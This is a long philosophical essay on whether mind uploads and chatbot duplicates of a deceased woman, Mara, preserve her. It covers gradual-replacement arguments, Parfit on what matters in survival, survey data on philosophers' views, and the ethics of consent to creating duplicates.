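The optimistic argument starts from the procedure that Chalmers also uses to argue that emulations would be conscious, in which devices take over from a living brain's parts. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Mara's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Call her Mara₁ after one month, Mara₂ after two, and so on:

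1. For each month, Maraₙ₊₁ is the same person as Maraₙ.
2. If so, Mara₁₀₀ is the same person as Mara.
3. So Mara₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Mara.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the replacements killed Mara. As in the argument about consciousness, the surgeons could keep dividing that step until the loss of a single neuron had to be fatal, yet people lose neurons all the time. A critic might instead say that Mara gradually ceased to exist, as a heap of sand does when someone removes it grain by grain. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in everyone's brain might then be slowly killing them too.

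The surgeons could also work faster. If Mara survives having her brain replaced over a hundred months, she should also survive if it takes a few hours, or a few minutes. At the extreme, they replace the whole brain at once, which is hard to distinguish from destroying it and starting an emulation. If she survives that too, the optimists are right that a person can survive destructive uploading.

The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. Carpenters can replace a ship's planks over the years and still have the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from new timber, it is another ship. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is much more confident that a person could survive gradual replacement, and calls it the safest method. Gradual replacement requires a living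 brain and Mara is dead, so this offers her daughter no comfort.

### Whether the speed of replacement matters

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement and scanning preserve the person equally well. If they are right, Chalmers's confidence about the first should extend to the second. To make the comparison fair, they assume that the scan leads to an artificial brain physically identical to the one gradual replacement would have produced. An emulation on an ordinary computer would need a further argument. They then compare both procedures with a third, in which a tiny device beside each neuron in a living brain learns that neuron's behaviour, and all the devices take over at the same instant.

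The main difference between instant replacement and scanning is that the new brain forms in the patient's head instead of across the room. But each device still sits about 10 to 100 millionths of a metre from the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's work always moves to a new place. Wiley and Koene ask how a person could survive a jump of that size but not one of three metres. Any cut-off seems arbitrary. A sliding scale seems no better, since it would make a copy at the far end of the room slightly less Mara than one by the bed.

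They add that the tiny jumps in a whole brain total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. That total proves little, just as nobody crosses a country when a million people each take one step sideways. Their more modest point, that neither procedure moves a mind smoothly from place to place, still holds.

Wiley and Koene also can't find a believable cut-off in speed between instant and gradual replacement. Even gradual replacement would have to be quite fast. A procedure that ran day and night for 100 days would replace about 10,000 neurons a second, and one that took a single day would replace about a million. Critics may compare this to the paradox of the heap, in which a series of harmless steps leads to an absurd result. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a mound of sand differs from a single grain, but nobody has shown that the fast and slow procedures differ at all. They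 recommend the simpler theory, on which speed is irrelevant.

Weber thinks this overlooks how people judge other things. Mara's neighbour keeps the same shed if he replaces one board each spring, but not if he burns it down and puts up a matching one by evening. Weber thinks speed matters only as a sign of whether the thing's own earlier state produces its later state. Metaphysicians call this immanent causation, and its absence is why a sculptor couldn't bring back a statue that had crumbled centuries ago, even by reassembling the same dust in the same shape.

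He illustrates the idea with an object of 100 parts. A replacement part needs three units of time to settle in, after which it counts as one of the object's old parts. After ten units, the share of old parts depends on the rate:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Old parts helping to cause the next state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 0% |

So Wiley and Koene were wrong to think that slow and instant replacement differ only in speed, but the further difference may not settle whether the person survives. Weber chose the three units for illustration, and nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become part of Mara's brain, or what share of old parts would be enough. He admits that survival may be indeterminate in borderline cases, and that this is much harder to accept about oneself than about a shed. His argument also assumes that a person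 needs the same continuing hardware. Someone who accepts the wide psychological view could agree with every number in the table and still think that the emulation was Mara.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both procedures. They argue that a person would have to move from the brain to the computer, and Wiley and Koene quote their complaint that "this sort of motion is oddly discontinuous". They also think slowing the process down doesn't help. According to Goldwater, they hold that there must still be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new system begins. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood gradual uploading. When devices replace neurons one at a time, the system goes from wholly biological to 99% biological and so on, with no such moment. His answer works for replacement inside a living head, but the emulation made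 after Mara's death began at a definite moment, when a technician switched it on.

Wiley and Koene are optimists, but their comparison doesn't require optimism. If both procedures preserve the person or neither does, someone who is sure that scanning kills could conclude that gradual replacement does too.

### Faxing a person

Goldwater thinks much of this debate depends on confusion about what uploading is. As a child, he couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine sends only instructions, which a machine at the other end uses to mark a different sheet. Uploading works the same way, whether it's a holiday video or a brain that is uploaded.

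Only information can travel like this, so Goldwater concludes that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like a novel. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content with good copies, because each one contains the novel, but a painter whose canvas burns will not be content with a photograph of it. The Leeds and Lyon emulations are both fully Mara if she was like the novel, but they are reproductions if she was like the painting.

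This causes trouble for people who rely on Locke. In his example, the prince's soul carries the prince's memories into the cobbler's body, whereas a scanner sends only the content of the memories, like a fax machine. According to Goldwater, the leading theories of identity, including Locke's, treat a person as one particular thing, so they can't allow a copy made this way to be her. A defender of the wide psychological view would reply that a particular person can continue through a scan as long as the right causal chain links the original to the copy. Goldwater needs to show that this chain isn't enough, and the analogy with paintings helps only if people are like paintings in this respect.

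Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are abstract. The idea that they are faces two objections. An abstract thing, such as a novel, can't have cold feet or look forward to a visit. Mara did such things, which suggests that she was a particular thing in the world, even if a great deal of information described her. A novel also exists while every copy sits unread. If Mara were the same kind of thing, a complete record of her brain on a shelf might preserve her as well as a running emulation would, and hardly anyone who hopes to be uploaded wants to be preserved as a stored record.

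He also rejects Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre does not send anyone a fax. Likewise, gradual "uploading" only repairs one object with new parts, so the fact that Mara could survive it is no evidence about whether she could survive transmission. Weber considers whether to call the gradual procedure "uploading" a verbal matter. He is right, but the distinction between repair and transmission still gives a pessimist a reason to accept the hundred-month procedure and reject the scan.

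The main theories give these answers about who would be Mara in four situations:

| View | Gradual replacement in life | One emulation after death | One emulation while she lives | Two emulations after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide psychological view with a strict no-branching rule | The patient | The emulation | Nobody | Nobody |
| Closest continuer | The patient | The emulation | The living woman | Nobody |
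| Lewis, if a scan is a good enough cause | The patient | The emulation | Two people who shared her past | Two people who shared her past |
| Same brain | The patient, if Weber is right | Nobody | The living woman | Nobody |
| Biological view | The patient, if her body stays alive | Nobody | The living woman | Nobody |
| Soul | Whoever has her soul | Unknown | Presumably the living woman | Unknown |

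### Settling it by convenience or by counting heads

Walker suggests that if the arguments are evenly balanced, people might ask which theory would be better for society. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who expected to survive replication could kill his rival, go through the machine, and come out legally innocent. Walker takes this as some reason to prefer the psychological view. But a court could hold the replica responsible without deciding that he was the murderer, much as a company can inherit the debts of one it takes over. The law would need a rule about copies, but a rule that treated the replica as the murderer could be a good one even if he were actually a different person.

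*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which was sent to 7,685 philosophers and completed by 1,785 (23%). About 1,000 answered the question on mind uploading, which described replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, 27.5% favoured survival, and 18.4% gave another answer. Opinion was more evenly divided on teletransportation with new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. Philosophers who favoured survival in one case tended to favour it in the other (correlation 0.65).

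The result is surprising because the psychological view was the most popular theory of personal identity in the same survey, with 43.7%, against 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for a further fact. In the 2009 survey, according to Chalmers, people who held the psychological view favoured survival in the teletransporter case by 67% to 22%. Some of them may accept only the narrow version. Others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious. In 2020 only 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 67.1% thought that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. A philosopher who thinks the emulation wouldn't be conscious will answer "death", whatever they think about a conscious one. The 54.2% is therefore not a measure of how many would deny that this emulation, which is assumed to be conscious, was Mara.

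People who preserve brains for a living are more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners and received 22 replies. They asked whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would be a real revival for the respondent, or for someone the respondent knew who had signed up for preservation:

| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 (59%) |
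| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 (18%) |

There are so few respondents that each accounts for almost five percentage points, and the group is again favourable. McKenzie and colleagues also regret offering "mostly or fully" as a single answer, because someone who mostly expects to survive may still have serious doubts.

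The two surveys show that neither answer has anything close to a consensus among philosophers, so the custodian would be wrong to tell Mara's daughter that experts regard the emulation as her mother, and a sceptical uncle would be wrong to tell her that philosophers have refuted the idea. The surveys can't show which answer is right. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't claim that their results are a guide to it. Correcting for respondents' gender and specialism moved the uploading figures by less than half a percentage point, so those two factors don't explain the result, but even a fair sample of philosophers could be mistaken.

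Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading becomes possible, and people see friends and relatives go through it and report that everything seems the same, most will come to regard it as survival. He is probably right about what they will believe, but a perfect replica of a dead friend would give the same report. They may only have got used to the copies, without learning anything new about whether the person survives.

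## Whether a copy can keep what matters without being the same person

Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation is Mara, so her daughter may wonder how much depends on the answer. Derek Parfit, who imagined the teletransporter, thought very little does. In his view, people value staying the same person because it normally comes with something else they have reason to care about. If he was right, a copy might provide that other thing without being the same person.

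### One woman becomes two

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues for this with a case he calls My Division. Suppose Mara had been one of identical triplets, and that an accident fatally injured her body and her two sisters' brains. Surgeons divide her brain and put one half into each sister's body. Parfit assumes that each half can do everything the whole brain did. Two women wake up with Mara's memories and character, and each believes she is Mara. His argument then runs as follows:

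1. Mara would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into one sister's body.
2. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so she would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. If surgeons move both halves, she can't be both women, because they are two different people. Nothing makes her one of them rather than the other, so the best description is that she is neither.
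4. But her relation to each woman is just what it would have been if the other half had been destroyed, and then she would have survived. Her prospect is therefore not nearly as bad as death.
5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Most of the argument's force comes from step 4. Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He compares people who dread division to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double their remaining years would be death. Division differs only in that the extra years run alongside the others.

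What both women do have, according to Parfit, is relation R, which is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of the overlapping chains they form. He summarises how identity (PI) depends on relation R in a formula:

PI = R + U

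U, for uniqueness, means that Mara has relation R to only one future person. Division removes U but not R. Whether U holds for one of the women depends on what happened to the other half of the brain, perhaps in a different hospital, and Parfit thinks this can't greatly change the value of Mara's relation to her. It might make a small difference. If Mara had most wanted to write a particular book, both women would want to write it, but it would be pointless for both to do so. If she had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each woman could take one career.

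The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit had to show, not assume, that relation R is what matters. Parfit (1993) replied that his argument assumed only that identity is one-one and that what matters need not be. This is a fair defence, but it limits what the division case can prove. Each of the two women has half of Mara's living brain as well as her psychology. The case doesn't show which of these makes Mara's prospect better than death, and an emulation has only the psychology.

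### From half a brain to a scan

Parfit's conclusion extends to copies only if relation R can have any cause. He defends this claim by comparing a replica's memories to the sight of a blind woman who is given artificial eyes. The eyes send the usual signals along her optic nerve, so she has the kind of visual experiences she used to have, and they reliably match what is in front of her. Parfit thinks this is just as good as seeing, even if real seeing requires natural eyes. He thinks the same is true of memories that reach a replica by an unusual route.

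Otsuka (2016) argues that you have good reason to anticipate the experiences of someone who results from your division, because you become that person, even though they are somebody else. He thinks a replica merely replaces you, so you have no such reason to anticipate its experiences. If he is right, the living Mara could look forward to waking up after surgeons divided her brain, but not to waking up as an emulation.

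Parfit could ask what "becoming" someone adds beyond the survival of some brain tissue, and why that tissue should matter if other material can serve the same function. That is a good question, but the example of the artificial eyes doesn't settle it. The woman who receives them exists both before and after the operation, whereas Otsuka doubts that Mara has anything to look forward to after the scan. The division case therefore gives Mara a better reason to be calm about surgeons splitting her brain than about technicians scanning it.

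### Whether identity matters after all

The philosopher Mark Johnston accepts Parfit's judgement about division but not the conclusion Parfit draws from it. Johnston thinks he would definitely survive only if just one half of his brain survived, yet he says he would not make a significant sacrifice to ensure that. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, quotes his explanation that caring about both resulting people is "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case". Ordinary concern for your own future presupposes that exactly one person will continue your life and that it is settled who that is. Division breaks these presuppositions, so extending the concern to both people doesn't show that identity never matters.

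Garrett replies that Johnston hasn't shown that self-concern depends on having only one successor. People have always had self-concern and only one successor, but that doesn't make having only one a condition of self-concern. He adds that if "special concern" means concern for oneself, it is trivially true that people can have it only for themselves, and that if it means strong concern, people have it for their children too.

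Garrett is right that Johnston needs a further argument. But Parfit's argument has a similar gap, since people could reasonably do without identity in one strange situation and still value it in all the usual ones. An emulation would be another strange situation, so even someone who agreed with Johnston might extend their self-concern to it. But Johnston extends that concern only to relation R based in the brain, and Mara's emulation has none of her brain.

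*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* sets out Johnston's second objection, which is to a more general argument he attributes to Parfit. In Parfit's view, a person's identity over time just consists in facts about their body and mind. The argument is that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter, so identity can't. Johnston replies that if everything consists in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, the same principle implies that nothing matters. He thinks a whole can have value that its parts lack, as a painting does when its paint and canvas matter only because of the painting.

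Parfit conceded that the principle fails in general, but he applied it where the relation between the facts is a matter of concepts. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he gives the example of several trees growing together on a hill. If you know about the trees and then learn that there is a copse on the hill, you have learned only what people call such a group. He thinks identity is similar. If Mara's daughter knew everything about how the emulation's body and mind were related to her mother's, she would learn nothing more about what had happened from being told "it's her". Facts about particles are different, because someone who knew where all of Mara's particles were would still need chemistry, biology and psychology to understand her.

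Johnston replied that Parfit's view of persons can't be a truth about concepts, because Parfit himself thought that evidence of reincarnation could have shown it false. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* agrees that Parfit never adequately answered Johnston, and instead defends a more radical Buddhist view that anything made of parts, including a person, is a useful fiction. Most mourners would find this view harder to accept than either side of the original dispute.

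Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and Reductionism*, also defends the boundaries that people draw because of their deepest practical concerns. He thinks that if those concerns survive criticism, the boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". By that standard, Mara's daughter wouldn't be mistaken to still care whether the emulation was her mother after learning all the other facts. Johnston seems right about the general principle, but it doesn't refute the division argument, which depends on a judgement about one prospect, not on a theory of how facts get their importance.

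### How far technicians can edit the contented copy

If Parfit is right that connectedness is what matters in survival, then what matters comes in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. He shows this with a series of imaginary cases. In the first, surgeons do nothing to him. In the next, they replace a few of his cells, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. They replace more cells in each later case, until in the last they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at thirty.

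The person at the near end of the spectrum is Parfit, and the person at the far end is someone else. There may be a precise point between them where replacing a few more cells would end Parfit's life, although nobody could ever discover it. Parfit finds it less implausible that the question "Will that be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. He would still know everything that was going to happen, including which memories and traits would remain.

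The always-content emulation lies on a similar spectrum. Suppose the technicians can set its contentment anywhere from 0 to 100. At 0 it is the plain emulation. At 5 it no longer lies awake over bills, at 30 it no longer gets angry with the council, and at 60 it can describe the funeral of Mara's sister without sadness. At 100 nothing anyone says can upset it. There is probably no setting at which Mara suddenly disappears.

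Parfit thinks the value of an edit depends on what the person thinks of the features they would lose or gain, as well as on how many connections remain. Keeping nine-tenths of the connections therefore need not be nine-tenths as good as ordinary survival. He imagines that hypnosis removes his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the person who woke up, but he might welcome the change. By contrast, someone whose life had meaning only because of socialism and Wagner should dread merging with a conservative who hated Wagner, because the resulting person would have no firm politics and no ear for music.

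Mara might have been glad of the early settings on the dial, which would have stopped her lying awake over bills. The later ones affect nearly everything she cared about. Part of loving her granddaughter was being distressed when the girl was ill. With the dial at 100, the emulation remembers the girl's birthday and still buys her a present, but stays just as cheerful when it hears she is in hospital. It remembers Mara's past but has lost most of her attachments. If Mara had spent forty years severely depressed, she might still have preferred this emulation to an accurate copy. Her values before the edit are the ones that count, because the emulation will be content with the edit whatever it removed.

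Turning the dial slowly wouldn't solve the problem. If the technicians moved it one notch a month, each month's emulation would be strongly connected to the last, so there would be psychological continuity from 0 to 100. Parfit argues that continuity isn't enough. Suppose you knew that in two days you would remember only what happened to you tomorrow. The chain of memory would be unbroken, but you would have lost your memories of everything before that, and most people would deeply regret the loss. So Chalmers may be right that someone could survive a complete overhaul of her mind in small steps, but she could still lose most of what she had reason to keep.

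Even the plain emulation would change if it ran for long enough. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections last only for a limited period, such as five hundred years. One of them who says "I once explored the Himalayas" may remember nothing about it. If Mara's emulation ran for a thousand years, it might have as little direct connection with her as a stranger does, even if nobody had ever edited it. The custodian could slow this change by preventing the emulation from forming new memories or interests, but that would give it a poor sort of life.

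### Slivers of a person

If what matters comes in degrees, perhaps Mara's chatbot has a little of it. Karpus and Strasser call such a small amount a "sliver" of personhood. They discuss a "zombie replica", a duplicate that isn't conscious but whose answers depend on what the original believed and wanted. They leave open whether psychological connections require consciousness. If consciousness isn't required, Mara's chatbot could carry a sliver of her, because her beliefs still shape what it says. If it is, the chatbot carries nothing of her and can only pass her influence on to conscious people, as a book does.

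Readers interpret the words a book's author chose, whereas a chatbot generates new wording and so does some of the interpreting itself. If Mara's granddaughter reads in a letter that Mara distrusted banks, she can be fairly sure that Mara wrote it, but if she learns it from the chatbot, she may be adopting an opinion Mara never had. Karpus and Strasser therefore recommend that each duplicate indicate to users how strongly it is connected to the original, though they accept that this will be hard to measure.

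They also realise that their conclusion sounds absurd. If a book can extend a sliver of its author, parts of Jesus and Muhammad might continue to exist in everyone who follows their teachings. Someone could respond by rejecting their starting point, or by requiring that anything that extends a person form beliefs and intentions of its own. The other option is to accept the conclusion but insist that these slivers are far too little to make up a person.

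Karpus and Strasser distinguish a "sliver" of a person from other kinds of influence. If Mara's nephew became a banker to annoy her, she influenced him, but he carries no sliver of her. To carry one, he would have to sincerely adopt one of her beliefs or desires, and perhaps also get it from her rather than arrive at it independently. A sliver is therefore a kind of influence in which a feature of the original person reappears because the original had it.

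On that definition, a chatbot's sliver may be much thinner than its fidelity score suggests. Parfit counts only "distinctive" connections. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing in two. The fiftieth in line inherits from the first, Eve, the ability to speak and swim, but nothing that set Eve apart from most of her neighbours. By the same standard, the chatbot's good English isn't a sliver of Mara. Nor is an opinion that the model inferred from women of her age and politics, even if she shared it, because it didn't come from her. The interview study suggests that a high score can include many such matches.

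The word "sliver" can also mislead, because slivers of Mara in different people wouldn't add up to her survival, however many there were. If a thousand readers each adopted a different one of her thousand opinions, every opinion would still have a believer, but nobody would hold them all or remember her wedding. The slivers could add up in a single conscious emulation, if Parfit is right, because thousands of connections would then hold between Mara and one later being. An unconscious chatbot would not remember her wedding, however many letters it drew on.

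The philosopher Patrick Stokes's distinction between persons and selves describes the chatbot more clearly. Karpus and Strasser report that he thinks someone could persist in a zombie replica as a person but not as a self. Only a self can look forward to an experience or remember having had one. Mara might persist for other people if her daughter could still ask her advice and tease her about her jam. Suppose the living Mara had learned that strangers would insult the chatbot every day. She might have minded, as she would have minded graffiti on her grave, but she would have had no reason to dread how the insults would feel.

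Karpus and Strasser measure everything on one scale of psychological connectedness instead of adopting this distinction. For Mara's daughter, Stokes's version seems more useful, because a single score could hide that the copy keeps something for her but nothing for Mara. Still, "persisting as a person" overstates what a chatbot that invents half its opinions can do. It would be more accurate to say that the chatbot lets Mara's family go on treating her as someone they can talk to.

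### Which goods of a longer life a duplicate could supply

People usually want a longer life to achieve particular aims. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that digital duplicates may help people achieve some of these aims, though they accept that duplicates may not literally extend a person on the dominant philosophical accounts.

Some of these aims require the person to experience something firsthand. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) gives the example of a parent who has died. A duplicate can't let the parent hear their child's piano recital, but it might finish the long letter of advice the parent meant the child to read at eighteen.

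Unfinished projects, such as Mara's dictionary of river names, look like the most promising case. *Who Achieves What* (2025) asks whose achievement it would be if a duplicate completed such a project, and argues that the goods of life extension have a subjective dimension. Whether a duplicate could keep what matters here depends on what Mara wanted. If she wanted the dictionary to exist, the duplicate can give her that, but so could any good lexicographer. If she wanted her own methods to shape every entry, the duplicate might do better than a stranger. If she wanted to finish it herself, an unconscious program can't fulfil her wish.

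Parfit answered a similar objection about division, that if your ambition is to be a successful novelist yourself, a resulting person's success wouldn't fulfil it. He replied that once you know how you are related to the resulting person, there is no further fact about whether that person is you, so nothing important can depend on it. This reply could support the case for Mara's emulation, which would remember starting the dictionary and would want to finish it for her reasons, but not the case for the chatbot, whose connection to her is much weaker.

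Battisti (2025), in *The Authenticity Requirement*, argues that using duplicates for legacy and relationships can be self-defeating. Suppose Mara wanted people to know what she thought about rivers, and her duplicate publishes a short essay under her name every week. After ten years there are 520 essays she didn't write, and a reader will have more trouble finding out what she thought than if the duplicate had never existed. If she only wanted people to look after rivers, it matters much less that she didn't write the essays.

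Part of the solution may be to build different duplicates for different purposes. D'Alessandro and colleagues expect each person to have several, and they think Iglesias and colleagues write as though each person would have one general-purpose duplicate. Besides the project surrogate and the family heirloom, D'Alessandro and colleagues describe a public legacy, which museum visitors might talk to, and a research archive for historians. The public legacy would convey someone's public character without their private memories. The archive would need those memories but might not need the person's quirks, because historians often want to know what life was like for ordinary people.

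They give practical reasons for keeping these apart. A duplicate that knew everything could reveal family secrets to a stranger who tricked it. Some purposes also conflict. A young widow might want her husband's heirloom to keep changing as she grows older, while another purpose might require a duplicate that never changes. An archive that quoted Mara's letters without guessing would largely avoid the authenticity problem, though it would be dull to talk to.

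D'Alessandro and colleagues ask which of these fragments would be most like the original person. If the archive had Mara's memories and the surrogate had her plans, each would be less connected to her than one duplicate with both. Several specialised duplicates might therefore serve her aims better than a single one, even though each preserved less of her.

### Relationships and love

Voinea and colleagues distinguish a relationship's instrumental value, which is what people get from it, such as advice, support and entertainment, from its intrinsic value. They think a relationship has intrinsic value only if both partners experience it, which usually leaves them with shared memories. A duplicate of Mara can provide some instrumental value by telling jokes as she did and listening to her daughter's complaints about work, but it can't provide intrinsic value if it experiences nothing. At most,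 they say, it can help the daughter maintain her own memories and so preserve a residue of the old relationship's intrinsic value.

Iglesias and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that duplicates may extend personhood "in a relational sense". If relationships help to make people who they are, perhaps Mara's family can sustain part of who she was by continuing to treat her as a mother and grandmother. But they could also do that at her grave or with a photograph. Unlike those, the chatbot answers them, and Battisti's worry about authenticity applies to its answers.

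A conscious emulation would be a much better candidate for keeping what matters. Parfit considers a man who has loved a woman, Mary, for years. If she died, his love shouldn't simply transfer to her identical twin, who has no history with him. Parfit thinks it should transfer to a replica of Mary, because the replica would seem to remember their whole life together and would go on developing as Mary had. The man would have no good reason to stop loving her only because she was a replica.

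This argument assumes that relation R with any cause contains what matters, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Otsuka. Parfit also limits it to cases with one replica at a time. If there were fifty replicas of Greta Garbo, someone might love the type they all belong to, but a type, like a number, couldn't love him back. He might come to love one replica through the time they spent together, which would lead him away from loving the type. Similarly, Mara's daughter might at first love the Leeds and Lyon emulations equally but grow closer to the one she has breakfast with.

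### Whether copies make a person less valuable

Even a copy that gave people what they wanted might lower the value of what it copied. Mara's attention was precious partly because it was scarce. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) examine whether duplicates threaten people's value by making them less scarce. They note that many philosophers think scarcity adds to the value of a life, but that people can also see scarcity as a tragedy because it limits what anyone can do.

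Danaher and Nyholm then distinguish two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many ends at once or indefinitely. Duplicates can reduce it, with good or bad results. A duplicate of Mara could help ten students with river names on the same afternoon, though the hundredth duplicate might add very little. Intrinsic scarcity exists because nobody can copy a person's identity and experiences into someone else. Even a conjoined twin who saw almost everything you saw couldn't replace you. Danaher and Nyholm think duplicates don't reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even heighten it, perhaps as cheap prints can make people more eager to see the original painting.

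Voinea and colleagues reply that relationships are scarce in their own way, because people can maintain only a limited number of them, and only to a limited depth. A duplicate can ease the limit on number. For example, an influencer's duplicate could chat with thousands of followers who would otherwise never get a reply. A duplicate can't directly ease the limit on depth, which depends on conscious attention, but it might do so indirectly by freeing the original person's time. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a duplicate could keep a lonely grandparent company between video calls and send the grandchild a summary.

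That indirect benefit requires a living original. Mara is dead, so the chatbot can't free up any of her time, and talking to it takes up her daughter's. It gives her daughter more conversation that sounds like Mara, but none of Mara's attention, which was what her daughter felt she had too little of.

The claim that copying leaves intrinsic scarcity untouched is convincing for chatbots but less so for emulations. Voinea and colleagues point out that Danaher and Nyholm sometimes use "intrinsic scarcity" to mean that a person is unique, and sometimes to mean that a person has their own subjective point of view. The Leeds and Lyon emulations, if conscious, would each have their own point of view, so each would still be scarce in the second sense. But two people would now have the character and memories that only Mara used to have.

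Making more emulations would also make other people's attention scarcer. Parfit admitted that, if he divided, the woman he loved could not give both resulting people her undivided attention. Similarly, the Leeds and Lyon emulations would both want to spend Saturday afternoon with Mara's granddaughter, who could not give each of them the whole afternoon.

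## What the original's consent can and cannot settle

Mara's daughter may conclude that the chatbot keeps little of what mattered to her mother but still want to talk to it. She may then wonder whether her mother would have minded. The custodian shows her a form that Mara signed two years before she died, allowing the company to use her interviews and letters "to preserve her for her family".

### Records, copies and replacements

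Mara could have meant several things by signing. She may have let the company use her records, by storing and reading her letters. She may also have let it create a copy that writes new sentences in her name. Or she may have agreed that a copy could replace her. After her death, that would mean letting the copy take her place in the family. During her life, it could mean letting technicians destroy her brain so that an emulation could carry on instead.

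Permission to use records doesn't include permission to make a copy of the person. If Mara had given 400 letters to the county archive, she would have expected historians to quote them, but not a copy of her to write a 401st. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* illustrates the difference with the holodeck, a room in the television series *Star Trek* that can generate interactive versions of people who never agreed to it. The problem there goes beyond collecting or revealing information about a person, because there is now enough information to produce an artificial version of them. Museums face the same question about Holocaust testimony, which Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*. A survivor who recorded an interview agreed to let strangers hear her answers, but a duplicate of her could answer questions she was never asked.

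Permission to make a copy doesn't include permission for the copy to replace anyone. Mara might have been delighted for a chatbot to tell her granddaughter stories but appalled if the family asked it who should get the house.

Even if Mara had agreed to be replaced, her agreement wouldn't make the copy her. Consent changes what other people may do to someone. Suppose technicians scanned Mara and Ilse in exactly the same way, and a clerk later finds that somebody forged Ilse's signature on the consent form. The clerk has uncovered a serious wrong against Ilse but learned nothing about whether she survived the scan.

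Some philosophers think that survival depends partly on a person's attitudes, or on the customs of the people around them. If so, Mara's conviction that she would wake up as an emulation might help make it true. But that conviction is separate from her signed consent, since she could have had either without the other.

### Consent based on a false belief

Consent to surgery counts only if the patient roughly understands what the surgeon will do. Suppose a salesman persuaded Mara, while she was healthy, to have a destructive scan by telling her, "You'll close your eyes here and wake up there." If the pessimists about uploading are right, the technicians killed her, and her signature wouldn't excuse them because she consented only to a procedure she expected to survive.

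Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be her, so an honest salesman couldn't tell her which belief is true. He could tell her about the disagreement and ask whether she would still want the scan if the emulation turned out to be a new person with her memories. If she said yes, her consent wouldn't depend on the disputed belief. If she wanted the scan only because she might wake up as the emulation, she would be gambling, which adults may do as long as they know they are.

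How much the salesman's false certainty matters depends on what she would be giving up. Suppose she could expect 20 more years of ordinary life, and the emulation would run for 100. Let p be the probability that the emulation would be her. Counting only years, the scan is the better choice if

p × 100 > 20

so p has to be above 20%. If she had two weeks to live, p would only have to be above about 0.04%. Nobody can calculate p, and people care about more than years. Still, a healthy woman who hears that p is 100% has been misled about the very thing her decision depends on, whereas a dying woman might have chosen the scan anyway.

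Companies that sell chatbots can cause a milder version of this problem. Someone who pays for a duplicate because he has read that his essence will live on has agreed to something the company can't supply. He may still be happy with a program that tells his grandchildren stories, but the company should have asked him whether he wanted that program.

### Five conditions for a permissible duplicate

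Danaher and Nyholm have proposed what they call a minimally viable permissibility principle, a rule they wanted most people to be able to accept whatever their moral theory. It says that people may create and use a duplicate if it meets five conditions. They don't claim that every condition is necessary, so a duplicate that fails one might still be permissible on other grounds.

One condition is informed consent to the creation and continuing use of the duplicate. The person must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to meet the duplicate before strangers do and veto it. They can also withdraw consent later, and anyone who plans a new use has to ask them again. Mara's form names the company but gives only a vague purpose, and it doesn't show that she ever tried the chatbot. If the company moves the chatbot to a more capable model next year, nobody can ask her.

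The duplicate must also do at least a little good, by a standard that other people could endorse. A daughter's comfort would count, unlike a fraudster's profits, so Mara's chatbot probably meets this condition.

Danaher and Nyholm add that people must know they are dealing with a duplicate. Mara's daughter knows this, but an elderly cousin with a failing memory may not when told that "Mara" wants to talk.

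Whoever runs the duplicate must take suitable steps to reduce its risks. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that this is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, points out that even if the file is well guarded, someone could interview the duplicate at length and train a new model on its answers. Limiting access to a few relatives could lower that risk but not remove it.

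Finally, the situation must not be one that morally requires the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening and sends a duplicate instead. Mara can't neglect anybody now, so the chatbot may tell stories in her place. But suppose her nephew, who quarrelled with her for years, asks the chatbot to forgive him. The chatbot's "of course I do" would be worth nothing, because only Mara could forgive him.

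There is therefore a reasonable case for the chatbot if the family keeps it private and knows what it is, but the vague form is a weak basis for anything more ambitious.

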